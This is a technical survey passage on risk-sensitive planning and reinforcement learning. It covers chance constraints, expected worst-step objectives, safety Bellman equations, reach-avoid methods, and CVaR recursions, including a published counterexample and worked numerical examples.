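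### The sum bound over long missions

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes the union bound as conservative, especially over long missions, but Ono and colleagues report little loss from using it in practice. Both can be right, because the bound's error depends less on the number of steps than on how failures are related.

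As with agent graphs, independence limits the error from summing the step risks. A policy that uses the whole summed budget Δ then has a true failure probability of at least 1 − e^(−Δ), however many steps there are. This minimum is 0.995% for a budget of 1% and 39.3% for a budget of 50%. A long mission leaves less risk for each step, but an exact method would also have to divide the budget among the steps.

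The bound can be very loose when one failure leads to more unsafe steps. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of drifting into a forbidden area and, if it does, stays there for 20 time steps. The true failure probability is 1%, but the bound, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps, is 0.20, so a planner with a 5% budget would reject the policy. Halving the length of each time step would raise the bound to 0.40, although the flight would be the same.

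Ono and colleagues measured the combined effect on a path-planning problem with 50 steps. The table gives the number of failures per 10,000 simulated runs.

| Allowed by the budget | Upper bound from the summed risk | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (budget of 10%) | 870 | 805 |
| 100 (budget of 1%) | 95 | 81 |
| 10 (budget of 0.1%) | 9 | 6 |

The gap between the first two columns comes from the multiplier search, and the gap between the last two comes from the union bound, apart from sampling noise. In the first row, independence between failures would by itself lower the 870 to about 830. The last row has only six failures, too few to measure how loose the bound is. The Mars results are also little help in measuring this, because only the final landing point appears to count as a failure, and the union bound is exact when its sum has a single term.

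For a fully observed model, the planner can avoid the union bound by counting only the first failure. Schmid and colleagues add a binary variable to the state, which is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. This at most doubles the number of states. The planner can then search for the multiplier as before, using the exact probability of failure. The optimum may still require a random choice between two policies. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) solves the same kind of problem with linear programming. Alyassi and Khonji calculate the exact probability recursively: the risk from a state is its own chance of failure, plus the chance of surviving it times the average risk from the next state.

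Schmid and colleagues warn that exact policies can be "controversial". When every safe action does badly on the planner's objective, the best policy may choose an action that will probably violate the safety requirement. The budget limits the failure probability averaged over all situations, so the policy does best by accepting failures where avoiding them would hurt the objective most. After the first violation, the planner also has no reason to avoid another. That doesn't matter for a lander that has crashed, but a drone that has strayed into restricted airspace should still leave as soon as possible. For the drone, it may be better to limit the expected number of unsafe steps.

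## Minimising the expected worst step when the agent can react

Because the agent can react to each loss, the planner looks for a policy. Limiting the probability of failure only requires the planner to record whether the agent has already exceeded a fixed limit, but minimising the average worst loss also requires it to record the worst loss so far.

### A choice that depends on the first loss

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example, converted here to losses. The first step's loss is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can choose a steady action, whose loss is always 0, or a risky one, whose loss is −1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

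| First loss | Expected worst loss, steady | Expected worst loss, risky |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 |

The risky action is better after a first loss of −1, because it usually keeps the worst loss at −1. It cannot help after a first loss of 1, because the worst loss stays at 1 even if the second loss is −1.

Both first losses lead to the same state, so a policy based only on the current state must choose actions the same way after either one. Always choosing the steady action gives an expected worst loss of 0.5, and always choosing the risky one gives 0.2. Choosing between them at random gives a value in between. An agent that remembers the first loss can take the better action in each case, which gives (−0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.15.

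### Charging each step only for raising the worst loss

The fix is to add the worst loss so far to the state and penalise each step only by the amount it raises that loss. Let l_t be the loss at step t and m_t the worst loss through step t. The first step's penalty is l_1, and each later step's penalty is max(0, l_t − m_{t−1}). For example, losses of 1, 4, 2 and 6 give penalties of 1, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the worst loss, 6.

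The charges add up to the worst loss of the whole run. If l_t is no higher than m_{t−1}, the worst loss so far stays the same and the charge is 0. Otherwise, the worst loss so far rises from m_{t−1} to l_t, and the charge equals this rise. In both cases, m_t equals m_{t−1} plus the charge for step t.

Since this is true of every run, it is also true on average for every policy. The policy with the lowest expected total charge therefore has the lowest expected worst loss. Each charge depends only on the new loss and the worst loss so far, so ordinary dynamic programming works on the larger state:

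V(s, m) = min over actions a of E[max(0, l − m) + V(s′, max(m, l))],

where V is 0 at the goal, l is the loss of the step and s′ is the next state. In the example, after a first loss of −1, the steady action has a charge of 1 and the risky one has an expected charge of 0.3. After a first loss of 1, the expected charges are 0 and 0.1. The recursion picks the risky action in the first case and the steady one in the second.

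Nägele and colleagues prove the same equality for other scores, with each step's reward redefined as the change it makes in the score. The state needs one extra number when the score is the product of the original rewards, and three when it is the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation. Existing algorithms need no changes and keep their guarantees. For example, the convergence proof still holds for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error.

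### The cost of the extra state

The worst loss so far is always one of the losses that can occur, so each original state needs at most one copy for each distinct loss, apart from the start. A problem with 1,000 states and 20 possible losses grows to about 20,000 states. Unlike the accumulated cost tracked by Roche and colleagues' planner, the worst loss so far doesn't take more possible values as the mission gets longer.

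If the losses vary continuously, the planner can round each one up to a multiple of some width w. Rounding raises the worst loss of any run by less than w, so the best policy for the rounded losses has an expected worst loss within w of the lowest possible. A neural network can instead take the worst loss so far as another input.

The search over limits that works for value-at-risk doesn't avoid the extra state. The expected worst loss is the lowest possible loss plus the area under the curve of outage probability against the limit, so one policy has to do well across all limits at once. In the two-step example, different policies are best at different limits:

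| Limit | Lowest possible outage probability | Outage probability of the best overall policy |
|---|---|---|
| from −1 to just below 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| from 0 to just below 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| from 1 to just below 2 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each interval has width 1, so the areas are 1.05 and 1.15. Adding the lowest possible loss of −1 gives 0.05 and 0.15. No policy achieves 0.05, because the agent would have to choose the risky action for the first limit and the steady one for the other two.

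The agent must also be able to measure its losses after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses this requirement for policies that track accumulated rewards, and it also applies to policies that track the worst loss. A drone may train in a simulator that provides its exact clearance but have no sensor to measure it in flight. The paper considers replacing the measured reward of each move with the expected reward from a learned model. That would fail in the two-step example, where the expected first loss is 0 whichever loss occurs.

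### Losses that no longer count

Like a planner that counts only the first violation, the agent has no reason to avoid later losses that are no higher than the worst so far. A drone that has already passed 10 cm from one wall is not penalised for passing 20 cm from the next.

Minimising the expected worst step can also keep the agent from ever reaching its goal. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* that a loop adds nothing to the objective if none of its losses exceeds the worst so far. A policy that circles forever can therefore score as well as one that reaches the goal.

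Zhang and colleagues solve this by limiting the number of steps. The planner must then also record how many steps remain, so a 50-step limit would turn the 20,000 states above into a million. They also let the user rank several objectives, such as the expected worst step first and the expected total cost second. The second objective discourages needless losses, but only among policies that tie on the first.

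### A speed penalty for a lunar lander

Nägele and colleagues tested the running maximum in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft in random wind. The usual score rewards a safe landing and slightly penalises engine use. They subtracted c times the highest speed reached during the descent from this score, where c sets the importance of staying slow. The speed penalties apply at individual steps, so the agent can add them to the usual rewards.

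They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The comparison agents instead had a penalty of c times the sum of squared speeds. With five agents for each value of c, those trained on the highest speed consistently had a better trade-off between the usual score and the highest speed.

The result is plausible because the two penalties can rank plans differently. A craft that covers 100 metres at 2 metres per step has a sum of squares of 200. If it covers 70 metres at 1 metre per step and the other 30 at 3 metres per step, the sum falls to 160 even though the top speed is higher. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the extra state contributed. Measuring that would require comparison agents with the same penalty on the highest speed but no record of it.

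The charges may also be harder to learn from on long tasks because most of them are zero. Nägele and colleagues used a related score, the best result found so far, and saw slow early learning when runs lasted many hundreds of steps.

### Earlier recursions without the extra state

Without the worst loss so far, the natural recursion is to store one expected value per state and replace addition with maximum:

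V(s) = min over actions a of E[max(l, V(s′))].

This is exact when outcomes are certain but, as shown earlier, not when V(s′) is an average over random ones. For any fixed loss l and random later loss X,

max(l, E[X]) ≤ E[max(l, X)].

The inequality holds because max(l, X) is never below l or X, so its average can't be below l or E[X]. The recursion therefore tends to understate the expected worst loss.

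An example from *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that this can change the choice of policy. The first step has a value of 6, and each of two policies then leads to one of two equally likely values. The following results treat these values as losses.

| Second loss | Recursion | True expected worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | max(6, 6) = 6 | 9 |
| 9 or 7 | max(6, 8) = 8 | 8 |

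The recursion picks the first policy, although the second is better. In the original example, the numbers are rewards and the aim is the highest maximum, so the recursion wrongly rejects the more variable option. When the numbers are losses, the recursion wrongly accepts the more variable option, which is the more dangerous mistake for a planner trying to avoid risk.

Quah and Quek proposed a learning rule for the maximum reward in 2006 and demonstrated it on a problem of deciding when to stop. According to Veviurko and colleagues, the rule wrongly swapped the expectation and the maximum. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the rule, proved that the corrected version converges and used it to design molecules. But when outcomes are random, the corrected rule can still converge to a value other than the expected maximum.

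Cui and Yu showed in 2023 that such rules are guaranteed to find the best policy only when outcomes are certain. They also extended the approach to other scores, such as the smallest bandwidth along a network route. Veviurko and colleagues then added the running maximum to the state, which makes the recursion correct for random outcomes. Their version discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which lets them prove convergence but changes the score. With γ = 0.99, a value of 10 counts as only 3.7 if it comes 100 steps later. Nägele and colleagues avoid changing the score on tasks that end after finitely many steps, because their charges need no discount.

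In the two-step example, Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's method always chooses the steady action, with an expected worst loss of 0.5. The published action values match a calculation that assigns a value of 0 to the end of the task, which makes a loss of −1 count as 0. If the end value were minus infinity instead, the same recursion would choose the risky action and achieve 0.2, which is the best possible without memory but still worse than the 0.15 possible with memory.

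Nägele and colleagues also compared the two methods on small grids where each action has only one possible outcome. Both methods are exact in theory on such grids. Agents with the extra state learned about as fast as agents using the other method and had slightly better final scores on average.

### The safety Bellman equation

Control engineers developed a similar recursion to test whether a system can stay safe indefinitely. Let l(s) be positive in a forbidden region and zero or negative elsewhere. The *safety Bellman equation* is then

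V(s) = max(l(s), min over actions a of V(s′)).

When outcomes are certain, V(s) is the lowest worst loss the system can achieve from state s onwards. If V(s) is zero or less, the system can avoid the forbidden region forever. As with known step losses, the state doesn't need to include past losses.

For learning, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ max(l(s), min over actions a of V(s′)).

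Repeated application converges to a single solution, which approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, the solution can give too little weight to distant hazards. Suppose the loss is −1 for n steps and then 3 forever, whatever the system does. The discounted value is −1 + 4γ^n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, it is about −0.46, which looks safe although the system is certain to enter the forbidden region.

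When outcomes are random, the planner makes a separate error if it replaces V(s′) with its average. Suppose the current loss is −1 and the worst later loss is −3 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The average of the worst later loss is −1.7, so the equation gives max(−1, −1.7) = −1, which looks safe. The true expected worst loss is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1.

Even the correct average isn't a reliable safety test. If the rare loss were 5 instead of 10, the expected worst loss would be −0.4, but the system would still fail 10% of the time. An operator who wants to limit how often the system fails should use the outage probability instead.

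One way to keep the equation exact is to plan for the worst possible outcome rather than the average:

V(s) = max(l(s), min over actions a of max over disturbances d of V(s′)).

This works without the extra state because taking maxima in a different order doesn't change the result. But the policy can be overcautious. In the two-step example, it would always choose the steady action, whose expected worst loss of 0.5 is more than three times the lowest possible.

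Another approach is to design a recursion whose solution gives a guaranteed minimum probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for *reach-avoid* tasks, in which the agent must reach a target without first entering a forbidden region. Discounting weakens the guarantee on long tasks, because a success after T steps has its value multiplied by γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps may be guaranteed only about a 13% chance of success. The paper introduces a correction factor to compensate.

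### Staying safe after reaching the target

The usual reach-avoid equation ignores what happens after the agent reaches the target. An aircraft could enter the right airspace on a course that makes a crash unavoidable. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent must reach a target and avoid hazards before and after reaching it, and tasks with two targets, which the agent can reach in either order.

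These tasks can require memory even when outcomes are certain. If the targets are on opposite sides of a junction, an agent following a fixed rule based only on position always turns the same way there, so it reaches only one of them. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state. For the task with hazards, these are the best target score and the worst hazard score so far. For the task with two targets, they are the best score so far for each target. They prove that when outcomes are certain, the agent cannot do better by remembering anything else about the past.

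They also show how to solve each task through simpler ones. For the task with hazards:

1. Use the safety Bellman equation to find V_A(s), the lowest worst hazard loss achievable from state s onwards.
2. Let d(s) be the target loss, which is negative inside the target. Replace it with max(d(s), V_A(s)), so that reaching the target counts as a success only if the agent can stay safe from there.
3. Solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with this new target loss.

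With two targets, the agent first solves the problem of reaching each one separately. It then values arriving at one target only by how well it can reach the other from there.

The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns the simpler problems and the combined one at the same time, with a separate neural network for each. It starts practice runs for the simpler problems from states that the agent visited in the combined task. Without these starting states, the algorithm did no better than standard methods.

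Sharpless and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods on simulated robots and an F-16 aircraft, with 1,000 test runs for each task. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two goals, but few reliably achieved both.

The proofs assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The algorithm also allows random actions during learning, and the researchers prove that its estimate then never exceeds the best achievable value. The agent can later remove this randomness by always taking its best action, but it can't remove randomness in the environment. When the environment is random, averaging over outcomes makes hazards look less severe, as in the safety Bellman equation, and understates how close the agent is likely to get to a target.

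To test the effect, they added random noise to the movements of a simulated running robot. On the task with hazards, DOHJ-PPO's peak performance was 8–22% ahead of the next best method until the highest noise level, where every method did about equally badly. With two targets, its lead was over 30% in all but one test. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method achieves them.

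### Combining safety with an ordinary task score

Most agents have to collect rewards as well as stay safe. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety value to cap the value of future rewards. Here higher values are better, and a negative safety value means danger. Leaving out the discount, the joint value of an action is

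min(reward + E[joint value of the next state], safety value of the action).

Rewards are never negative, so an action with a negative joint value must be unsafe. The agent learns the joint value and the safety value together, but updates the safety value faster so that the safety value keeps up with changes in the policy. The method also accounts for an adversary that chooses a disturbance after seeing the agent's action.

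For problems with finitely many states, Rao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning converges to the highest task value that a safe policy can achieve. The safety margin has to be multiplied by a large enough number that the cap doesn't affect the choice between safe actions. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the smallest safety value under a safe policy is 0.1, their formula requires a multiplier of 1,010. They warn that large multipliers can make learning unstable, so users have to tune the multiplier in practice.

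The safety value also uses an average over next states, which can hide rare failures. Suppose the current margin is 1, and an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state with a safety value of 1 and a 1% chance of leading to one with a safety value of −1. The average is 0.98, so the action looks safe despite the 1% chance of entering a state from which the agent can't guarantee safety. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that every action that could leave the safe region has a clearly negative safety value. This assumption is more reasonable if the adversary controls all the uncertainty, because the worst disturbance then determines the result.

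Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, in 11 simulated environments with adversarial disturbances. The results below are averages over five training runs with 300 test runs each. The safety filter is a separate controller that overrides the agent's actions near danger. The cost measures safety violations.

| Environment | JointSAC reward | JointSAC cost | Safety filter reward | Safety filter cost |
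|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 |
| Walker with a speed limit (v1) | 2,057 | 0.02 | 576 | 0.21 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.00 |

JointSAC's clearest advantage over the filter was its higher reward in ten of the 11 environments. Each method had a cost of 0.00 in seven environments, but the highest cost was 0.03 for JointSAC and 0.35 for the filter. Among all the methods compared, JointSAC had the highest reward in six environments. In four of the other five, every method with a higher reward also had more violations. JointSAC's remaining violations are consistent with the researchers' warning that the strict safety guarantee no longer holds once neural networks approximate the values.

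## Tail averages: recursions that fail and recursions that change the question

An operator who worries about rare disasters may care more about the CVaR, the average loss over the worst α share of runs, than about the expected loss. Most research on planning with CVaR is about the total loss of a run, not its worst step. Even for total loss, one recursion can return the wrong policy, though many researchers believed between 2015 and 2023 that it was exact.

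### The risk level as part of the state

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed adding the current risk level y to the state. This is the share of outcomes from the current state onwards that belong to the tail of the whole run. It starts at α and changes with every move. Leaving out the discount, the recursion is

V(s, y) = min over actions a of { l(s, a) + max over ξ of ∑_{s′} Pr(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

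The weight ξ(s′) is the next state s′'s share of the tail divided by its overall probability. Each weight lies between 0 and 1/y, and the weighted probabilities must add to 1. Suppose y is 0.5, and s′ has a probability of 0.5 but accounts for 60% of the worst half of outcomes. Its weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the new risk level is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, because the worst 60% of the outcomes from s′ are in the tail. The recursion takes the maximum over ξ because the tail consists of the worst outcomes.

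Since the risk level y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm computes V on a finite grid of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues stated that the result approaches the lowest possible CVaR as the grid gets finer, and that a single calculation gives the best policy for every α.

The test used a map with 3,312 positions and 80 obstacles, and 21 risk levels. Each move had a cost of 1, and hitting an obstacle had a cost of 40 and ended the mission. Some obstacles were then shifted at random to imitate errors in the map. Over 400 runs, the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times, while the policy with the lowest expected cost failed more than 120 times. When the α = 0.11 policy succeeded, its runs had costs only about 4% higher. This is good evidence that the method produces safer policies than minimising expected cost does, but it can't show that the policies are optimal,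 because the test included no other policy designed to minimise CVaR.

### A counterexample with two actions

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the claim with a small problem, converted here to losses. Each run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and has a single loss. In state 2, the loss is always −10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a steady action with a loss of 0 and a risky action with a loss of 50 with probability 0.4 and −100 with probability 0.6. The risk level α is 0.5.

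If the agent always chooses the steady action, the worst half of the runs are those that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it always chooses the risky action, the worst half is the 20% of runs with a loss of 50 and another 30% with a loss of −10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. The steady action is therefore better, and choosing at random between the two doesn't improve on it.

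The recursion has to compute the share of the worst half that comes from state 1, which in this problem is also the risk level in state 1. The table gives the weighted average loss for several values of this share.

| Share of the worst half from state 1 | Risky | Steady | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

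For a fixed policy, the CVaR is the highest value in its column, which is 14 for the risky action and 0 for the steady one. Both match the direct calculation, so the recursion evaluates these policies correctly. To find the best policy, the planner should take the maximum of each column and choose the lower maximum, which is 0. The recursion instead picks the better action in each row and then takes the maximum over rows, which gives −4.

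No policy has a CVaR of −4. The error comes from exchanging a minimum over policies with a maximum over weights, a step that the 2015 proof used without justification. A finer grid doesn't help, because −4 is the exact solution of the recursion. Taking the maximum over weights last can never give a larger value than taking it first, so any error from the exchange makes the risk look too low.

The policy can also be wrong. At a share of 0.6, the two actions tie, and if rounding puts the risk level slightly above 0.6, the recursion chooses the risky action and the true CVaR is 14. Several later algorithms rely on the same exchange, and Hau and colleagues point out that their result also affects an application to automated driving. They found a worse failure in a related tail measure, the entropic value-at-risk, for which a published recursion can be wrong even when the policy is fixed.

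### Why the risk level misleads the planner

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the problem to using the risk level both to describe which outcomes are in the tail and to choose the policy's action.

In the example, suppose the agent reaches state 1 at level 0.6 and takes the steady action. The true worst half then consists entirely of runs through state 1, which corresponds to a level of 1. But at level 1 the recursion uses the risky action, which has an average loss of −40, so it never evaluates the steady action at level 1, the case that determines the true CVaR. This conflict can't occur with a policy that ignores the risk level.

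Godbout and Durand also prove that no policy based on the state and the risk level can be best for every starting α in all problems. In their example with three actions, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state at the same risk level of 0.5, but a different action is best for each starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each α that matters, which loses one of the main advantages of the 2015 method.

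### Two recursions that do work

VaR has a recursion over risk levels that looks similar but finds the best policy. The planner divides the allowed probability of exceeding the VaR among the next states:

V(s, y) = min over actions a and shares y_{s′} of max over s′ of { l(s, a, s′) + V(s′, y_{s′}) },

where the shares must satisfy ∑ Pr(s′ | s, a) · y_{s′} ≤ y. This is a risk budget, but the sum is exact here instead of a union bound, because only one next state can occur.

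The planner chooses both the actions and the shares to make the result as low as possible, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The remaining maximum is over next states, and the agent can choose a different action in each one, so the planner can find the best action for each state separately.

In the example, let α be 0.2. The budget allows state 1 a share of 0.4 if state 2 gets none, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. At level 0.4, the risky action has a VaR of −100, so the larger value comes from state 2, and the VaR of the whole run is −10. With the steady action, it is 0. The recursion correctly picks the risky action, even though that action loses 50 in a fifth of all runs, because VaR doesn't measure how bad the tail is.

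Hau and colleagues extend the equations to longer runs. They also correct an earlier version that used a different quantile when more than one value qualified as the quantile. For example, if a fair coin gives 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median.

For CVaR, the planner can instead carry the accumulated loss, using another formula for the same quantity:

CVaR = min over w of { w + E[max(L − w, 0)]/α },

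where L is the total loss. With w fixed, the planner only has to minimise the average amount by which the total exceeds w. If b is w minus the loss so far, the recursion is

V(s, b) = min over actions a of E[V(s′, b − l)],

where V(goal, b) = max(−b, 0). The planner then searches over w. Both the search and the choice of policy are minimisations, so they can change places. Hau and colleagues state explicitly that their counterexample does not affect such methods.

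| w | Risky | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50 | 90 |
| −10 | 14 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

These are the formula's values for the two actions at α = 0.5. The lowest is 0, for the steady action, as it should be. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this kind of recursion for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and notes that a deterministic policy can reach the lowest CVaR.

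The drawback is the size of the state. Accumulated losses can take a different value after every history, and their range grows with the length of the run. Tasks without a fixed end cause another difficulty for learning algorithms. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the discounted version of the recursion finds optimal policies, but its only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives a learner no information about which action is better. The correct values grow without limit as the threshold does, so a bounded function can't represent them.

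### Nested risk measures

A third approach applies the risk measure afresh at every step:

V(s) = min over actions a of ρ(l + V(s′)),

where ρ could be the CVaR at level α. The planner first scores the last step, then treats that score as a known loss when it scores the step before, and so on. This is a *nested* risk measure. The recursion is exact, and the state needs neither a risk level nor an accumulated loss. But the number it minimises is generally not the CVaR of the whole run.

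The main argument for nesting is *time consistency*, which Chow and Pavone (2015) define in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*. If two sequences of losses are identical until some later time, and from then on the first is at least as safe as the second in every situation, then the first must also count as at least as safe now.

The CVaR of a whole run doesn't have this property. In the two-action example with α = 0.7, the steady action has a CVaR of −2.9 at the start and the risky one has 7.1, so the operator plans to take the steady action in state 1. Once the agent is in state 1, recalculating at the same level gives 0 for the steady action and −14.3 for the risky one. The operator would now switch to the risky action, although nothing unexpected has happened.

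A nested measure avoids such reversals because it builds the score at each step from the scores the planner will use later. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. Their method minimises expected cost while keeping a nested risk score below a limit. It adds the remaining risk allowance to the state and chooses a new allowance for each possible next state.

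One drawback of nesting is that the score depends on how the plan is divided into steps. In *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, Cominetti and Torrico (2013) compare two routes with normally distributed travel times. The first has two independent legs, each with mean 10 and variance 1. The second has a single leg with mean 20 and variance 3. They choose a CVaR level of about 38%, at which the CVaR of a normal variable is its mean plus one standard deviation.

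| Route | Nested score | Score as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 11 + 11 = 22 | 20 + √2 ≈ 21.41 |
| One leg | 20 + √3 ≈ 21.73 | 20 + √3 ≈ 21.73 |

The single-leg route has the better nested score, but the two-leg route is better when each route is judged as a whole. This is because nesting adds the legs' standard deviations, whereas for independent legs only the variances add. Redrawing the map with the two-leg route as a single road would lower its nested score from 22 to 21.41 and change the choice, although the journey would be the same. The gap widens with more legs, and one hundred such legs would have a nested score of 1,100, against 1,010 as a whole.

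A nested score can be lower than the CVaR of the whole run, so it isn't a safe upper bound. Chow and colleagues describe nested measures as very conservative because they allow the worst to happen at every step, but this holds only in some cases, such as the routing example. In the two-action example with α = 0.7, nesting selects the risky action with a score of −11.2, while the CVaR of the whole run is 7.1. Only the worst 40% of the outcomes from state 1 belong to the tail of the run, but nesting averages over the worst 70%, which includes many of the gains.

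Consistency is also possible without nesting. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) argue in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* that consistency depends on what information the state includes. They show that adding a probability constraint can make an ordinary planning problem inconsistent, and that a richer state restores consistency. The accumulated-loss method similarly enriches the state for CVaR. In the example with α = 0.7, the best threshold is w = −10. An agent that carries this threshold into state 1 compares an average excess of 10 for the steady action with 24 for the risky one, and keeps to the plan.

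If the operator wants to limit the average loss in the worst runs, adding the accumulated loss to the state is the better choice wherever the larger state is computationally manageable. Nesting makes more sense if the operator will actually reassess the risk at every stage and something outside the model, such as a daily review, sets the stages.

### What a recursion over states can't do

Cominetti and Torrico asked which measures never reverse a ranking when an independent step follows. They call this property *additive consistency*. It is order preservation for random totals, and it requires that if X is at least as safe as Y, then X + Z is at least as safe as Y + Z for every Z independent of both.

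The mean plus the standard deviation fails the test. Suppose one road to a junction has mean 11 and variance 1, and another has mean 10 and variance 5. Their scores are 12 and 12.24, so the first is better. Adding the same independent road, with mean 10 and variance 2, to both routes changes the scores to 22.73 and 22.65, so the second is better. CVaR and VaR also fail, since for normal variables both equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

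For a measure that rises by m whenever every loss rises by m, additive consistency is equivalent to ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent losses. A planner with such a measure can score each step once and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. Cominetti and Torrico proved that within three standard families of preferences (expected utility, Yaari's dual theory and rank-dependent utility), the only measures that qualify are the *entropic* ones,

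ρ(X) = (1/β) ln E[e^{βX}],

together with the mean, which is their limit as β approaches 0. A larger β gives more weight to high losses. The theorem requires the property to hold for all bounded random losses. A measure outside the entropic family may still cause no reversals among the particular routes on a given map.

A theorem in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives an even shorter list, but for a different kind of risk. The paper studies planners that don't know the transition probabilities. They treat the probabilities as random, compute the expected total for each possible model, and apply the risk measure to the distribution of those expected totals. Taking expectations averages out the luck of individual runs before the risk measure is applied.

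The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a discount factor below 1.
- The uncertain transition probabilities are independent between states, and the set of values they can take is convex, which means it has no gaps.
- The risk measure is *law-invariant*, so it depends only on the probability distribution of its input. It is also *monotone*, so it never falls when every outcome rises, and it isn't constant.
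- The value function depends only on the state, and the dynamic programming equation must hold for every problem of this kind.

If one unknown model stays fixed throughout, the only measures that satisfy the equations are the lowest and the highest possible value. If a new model is drawn independently at every step, the expectation also qualifies. Both results hold whether the equations evaluate fixed policies or find the best one. If continuity in the quantiles replaces the monotonicity assumption, only the expectation qualifies, and only when the model is redrawn at every step.

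An example in the paper shows why the one-step equation fails for the expectation when the model is fixed but unknown. A process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the expected total is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Putting this value into the one-step equation gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 ≈ 1.347. The two values differ because the equation uses an average of ½ for X even after the first step, but a process that has continued is more likely to have a high X.

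The proof first shows that the equations require the measure to be additive for independent quantities, which rules out CVaR. Monotonicity then leaves only mixtures of entropic measures and their limits. The measure must also double when every outcome doubles, because probabilities and discounts multiply future values, and entropic measures with a finite, non-zero β do not. In the routing problem nothing multiplies the later losses, so these measures can still work there.

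The theorem therefore doesn't rule out CVaR planning. Benyamine and colleagues name larger states, nested measures and direct gradient methods as ways around it. The accumulated-loss method, in a known model, is an example of using a larger state.

### From totals to the worst step

The counterexample of Hau and colleagues applies unchanged to the worst step, because each run has only one loss, which is both its total and its worst step. Replacing addition with maximum in the 2015 recursion introduces another error, which can make the result wrong even for a fixed policy. At level 1, CVaR is the mean, and as shown earlier, a recursion on means can understate the average worst step.

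The formula with w does carry over, with the running maximum m in place of the accumulated loss:

V(s, m) = min over actions a of E[V(s′, max(m, l))], where V(goal, m) = max(m − w, 0).

This is easier than the version for totals because the running maximum adds far fewer states. The best w is always one of the possible step losses, so if there are 20 possible losses, the planner solves at most 20 recursions, however long the run is. Each candidate CVaR belongs to a single policy, unlike the estimate for agent graphs, which can combine different paths.

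The VaR recursion also works for the worst step, with max(l, V) in place of l + V. The worst loss is at most v exactly when the current loss and all later losses are at most v, so the VaR of max(l, X) is the larger of l and the VaR of X. For a single α, the search over limits described earlier is simpler, because it doesn't need the risk level in the state.

Additive consistency doesn't carry over to the worst step, even for the mean. Suppose X is 0 or 10 with equal probability and Y is always 5.5. X has the lower mean, but after a step with a loss of 6, the average worst step is 8 for X and 6 for Y. The same reversal affects entropic measures, which rank losses by the average of e^{βX}, because the exponential of a maximum is the maximum of the exponentials. For independent steps, the outage probability at a fixed limit preserves the order.

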